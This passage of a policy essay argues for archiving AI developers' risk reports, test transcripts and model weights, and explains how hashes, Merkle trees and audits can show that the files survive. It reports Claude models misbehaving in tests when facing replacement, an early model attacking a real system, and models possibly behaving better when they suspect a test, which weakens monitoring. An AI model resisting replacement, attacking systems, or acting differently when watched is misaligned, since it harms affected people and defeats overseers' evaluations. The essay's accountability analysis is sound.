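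The state rules may also change before the first five years are up. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier AI law, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws.

### What published summaries leave out

A developer could keep every document it published and still leave later readers with the wrong impression. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which the company's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's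 leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but someone who had only that statement would think the company had ruled out a doubling.

Leaving examples out of a public report can matter as much as leaving out doubts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk that models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

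A reader of the public version might also conclude that the risk was low, but give the monitoring too much of the credit. If the company then applied the same monitoring to a more capable model, she would rely too much on it when deciding how far to trust that model.

The review does not replace the missing evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions.

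METR had much wider access for its October study of research speed, but much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to interpret it. Someone in 2046 will know what happened next and may be able to tell which interpretation was right, but only if they can see the evidence.

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An earlier study of four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that apart from the redactions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. A historian who has such a statement knows whether to look for missing material, but can find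 it only if someone has kept it.

Developers can't always tell in advance which files later scrutiny will need. Anthropic found its fourth security incident only because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. If the company had kept only the transcripts that seemed important in January, it might have deleted the ones it needed in August.

### Why a test score needs its context

Suppose only one line of the 2026 test file survives, recording that the model wrongly reported that all was well 2 times in 1,000. An engineer in 2050 would want to know whether the developer had tested the version it later sold, and whether the model had the same tools in the test as in a control room. She would also want to know how hard the testers had tried to make it fail, since a low error rate after an afternoon of testing is much less reassuring than the same rate after three months. The Code calls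 part of this work *model elicitation*, which means improving a model's performance in a test to find out what it can do.

She would also need to know in which runs the model identified a possible test. Suppose the full transcripts show that it mentioned this possibility in 600 of the 1,000 runs, and that both failures came in the other 400. The failure rate in those 400 runs is 0.5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent overall. If the model behaves better when it detects a possible test, the higher rate is the better estimate of how often it would fail in a real control room.

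Two failures are weak evidence, since both would fall among those 400 runs by chance about one time in six (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). But the pattern would show the engineer what to test next, and the single line would not. Even the transcripts may not be conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic's Risk Report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

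A transcript can also be misleading without the test settings. In Anthropic's four security incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Someone who read only the instructions and Claude's replies might think the incidents were exercises, but the network settings show that the victims were real. The models also ran without the released versions' security safeguards, so the transcripts are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could have made Claude do.

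Under the Code, evaluations should be reproducible, so that other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The engineer in 2050 could reproduce an evaluation only if she also had the model.

### Keeping the models themselves

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users are attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and the models themselves might have preferences or welfare that matter. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep the interviews. It did not mention people not yet born, although its point about research would apply to researchers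 in 2050.

When a company withdraws a model from its service, outside researchers can no longer repeat their experiments on it, even if the company has preserved the weights. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024. In early 2026, after retiring the model, the company kept it available to paying users and to developers who asked for access, but it did not promise to do the same for every model.

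The promise may also not cover the weights that a researcher would need to find out why the model in the January 2026 incident attacked a real system. That model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was not necessarily the version that Anthropic released or used widely in-house.

Neither SB 53 nor the Code's list of documents requires developers to preserve weights. Publishing weights has a similar effect to promising to preserve them. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models would survive even if both companies lost their own copies, because many other people have downloaded them. But nobody can recall those copies if the models prove dangerous, and the copies do not include the developers' internal test files.

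A promise that lasts for a company's lifetime is also weakest when the company merges or goes bankrupt. After a merger, the new owner might argue that the old company no longer exists, so the promise has ended. In a bankruptcy, whoever winds up the company has to raise money for its creditors. A recent model's weights might sell for a good price, but an old model's test file would bring in nothing and cost money to store.

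It is unclear whether SB 53 would require a company that only bought the files to keep them, because the law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or started to. According to Gluck, New York requires large developers to renew their registration whenever ownership changes. Officials would then know whom to ask for the files, but the new owner might already have deleted them. Depositing a second copy with an outside institution while the developer still has money would be safer.

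### A sample record

A record of the faulty 2026 model would have to serve the engineers who maintain the grid, anyone injured in a blackout, and the voters of 2063. It might look like this, though other dates could also be reasonable.

| Item | Holder | Who may read it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary of the model and its known faults, similar to a Key Information File | Developer, regulators and libraries | Everyone, from 2026 | Some readers can still avoid the harm |
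| List of derived models and the systems that use them | Developer, then a regulator | Everyone, with yearly updates | Engineers cannot repair copies they cannot find |
| Evaluation results, with the model version, test settings and signs that it suspected a test | Developer and a national archive | Regulators from 2026, everyone from 2031 | Their value to competitors fades |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Regulator and archive | Regulators within days, everyone after the repair or in 2031 | Other developers may have the same fault |
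| Raw test transcripts | Developer and archive | Approved researchers, from 2027 | Nobody knows yet which ones will matter |
| Decision rationale, including dissent | Archive, under seal | Independent reviewers in 2031, everyone from 2046 | Review comes while the decision-makers are probably still working |
| Names of junior staff | Archive, under a separate seal | A court if it needs them, everyone from 2076 | Staff can write frankly |
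| Model weights and the software to run them | Developer and a second secure site | Approved testers under supervision, with no public date | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Instructions that would help someone build a weapon | A government laboratory, or nobody | No opening date | The danger may never fade |

SB 53 allows a developer to destroy a redacted passage after five years, about when many trade secrets would have lost their value and publication would do the least harm. In the sample record, the public can instead read the evaluation results after five years.

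The woman born in 2045 could read nearly everything she needed as a voter by the time she turned eighteen. The record would also protect her before then, because the grid's engineers could read about the fault in 2026.

A reviewer would see the decision rationale in 2031, when they could still recommend a penalty or a change in how the company makes decisions. Opening it to the public in 2046 would be too late for most of that, but it would let people compare the company's reasons with twenty years of results.

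### Hazards, privacy and cost

Dividing up such records and limiting access to them would address most of the usual objections to keeping them. If a test shows that a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the archive can keep the date, the test method and the overall result without the explanation. A later reader would still learn that the developer knew the model was dangerous.

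The developer shouldn't decide alone which pages are too dangerous to keep, because it could also remove embarrassing ones. Before any pages are removed, an outside specialist could read them and sign a statement that they were hazardous. The dates for opening the records should also be subject to review, since a technique that looks harmless in 2026 may turn out to have a dangerous use by 2046.

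Privacy is a smaller problem than one might expect from the number of transcripts. The 481 million that Anthropic searched came from sources such as its security testers, evaluations and training environments, so many probably contain no customer conversations. Customer conversations would be worth keeping mainly when they were part of an incident. The archive could then remove names and addresses, though other details, such as those of a rare illness, can still identify someone. Researchers should read these conversations under supervision, and the developer should delete all other customer conversations on its normal schedule.

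Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to delay opening records than to destroy them, because most information that could help a competitor goes out of date. If a company still depended on a secret after five years, it could apply for an extension and explain why. Otherwise the records would open automatically.

Storing transcripts is cheap. If 481 million transcripts averaged one megabyte each, they would fill 481 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, one copy would cost about $115,000 a year, or roughly 0.02 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which SB 53 treats a developer as large. Paying people to find the hazards, protect users and keep old software working would cost more. A developer could limit that expense by keeping the transcripts closed and reviewing them only when a researcher had a specific question.

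### Getting people to write down their doubts

Staff may write less down if they expect strangers to read it. An engineer who thinks a release is reckless might tell her manager over lunch instead of sending a memo, and the archive would then have no record of her objection.

Existing protections help only in part. SB 53 protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities. The Code discourages retaliation against people who give authorities information about risks, and suggests anonymous surveys about whether staff feel able to raise concerns. But these protections are for people who speak up now, and the engineer may worry more about how a court or newspaper will interpret her memo in twenty years.

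The separate seal on junior names is meant to protect her. A law could go further and bar the use of an honest safety memo against its author, while still allowing its use against the company. Senior executives should not have the same protection, because they made the decision and later reviewers need to know who they were.

The company could also assign someone to write the best case against each release. Nobody could call her disloyal for doing her job, but she might still write a weak case to please her manager. The reviewer in 2031 could check for this by interviewing staff while they still remembered the argument. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly disagree strongly about releasing their most powerful models, so a file without any serious objection should make the reviewer suspicious.

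### Proving that the files are still there

Someone who opens the sealed file in 2046 will want to know that nobody has changed it since 2026. To make this possible, the developer can publish a *cryptographic hash* in 2026, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same code. The reader can calculate the code again in 2046 and, if it matches the published one, know that the file is the original.

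The code does not normally reveal what the file contains. But if the file held only the word "approved" or "rejected", an outsider could calculate the code for each word and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the code, and keeping that number with the file.

One code can also cover a whole archive. The developer calculates a code for each transcript, combines the codes in pairs to make new ones, and repeats the pairing until a single code remains. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. An archive of 481 million transcripts needs 29 rounds of pairing, because 2^29 is about 537 million. To prove that one transcript belonged to the archive, the developer has to supply only that transcript and 29 codes from the tree.

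But publishing a code in 2026 doesn't prove that the developer still has the files in 2036. An auditor can test this by asking for transcripts at random. If the developer has deleted 1 percent of them, a request for 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing transcript (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If the developer has deleted only the most embarrassing transcript, the chance that the request includes it is less than one in a million. Auditors should use random checks for the bulk of the archive and ask for the important files by name every year.

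If the developer can't produce a file whose code it once published, everyone will know the file is missing. A court could then presume the contents were unfavorable unless the developer had a good explanation, such as a user's legal right to have her data deleted. This would make destroying an awkward memo riskier than keeping it.

Sealing a file until 2046 is harder than proving that nobody has changed it. The archive could encrypt the file and divide the key among five institutions in different countries, so that any three could open it together but two could not. If each institution independently had a 20 percent chance of losing its part by 2046, the chance that at least three parts survived would be about 94 percent, compared with 80 percent if one institution held the whole key. However, three institutions might agree to open the file early. Someone might also break the encryption before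 2046, so the encrypted copies should stay in secure storage and the file should leave out the most dangerous details.

The archive should also calculate new codes with a stronger method before the current one fails. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1, an older standard. A dishonest developer could use such a weakness to prepare a frank file and a harmless one with the same code, and later produce whichever suited it.

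None of these techniques can show that a file was accurate when the developer sealed it, or that the developer included every test that went badly. Showing either requires a witness, such as an outside evaluator who watched the tests in 2026, kept her own list of them, and signed the code for each result on the day of the test. The reader in 2046 could then compare her list with the developer's file and see whether any tests were missing.
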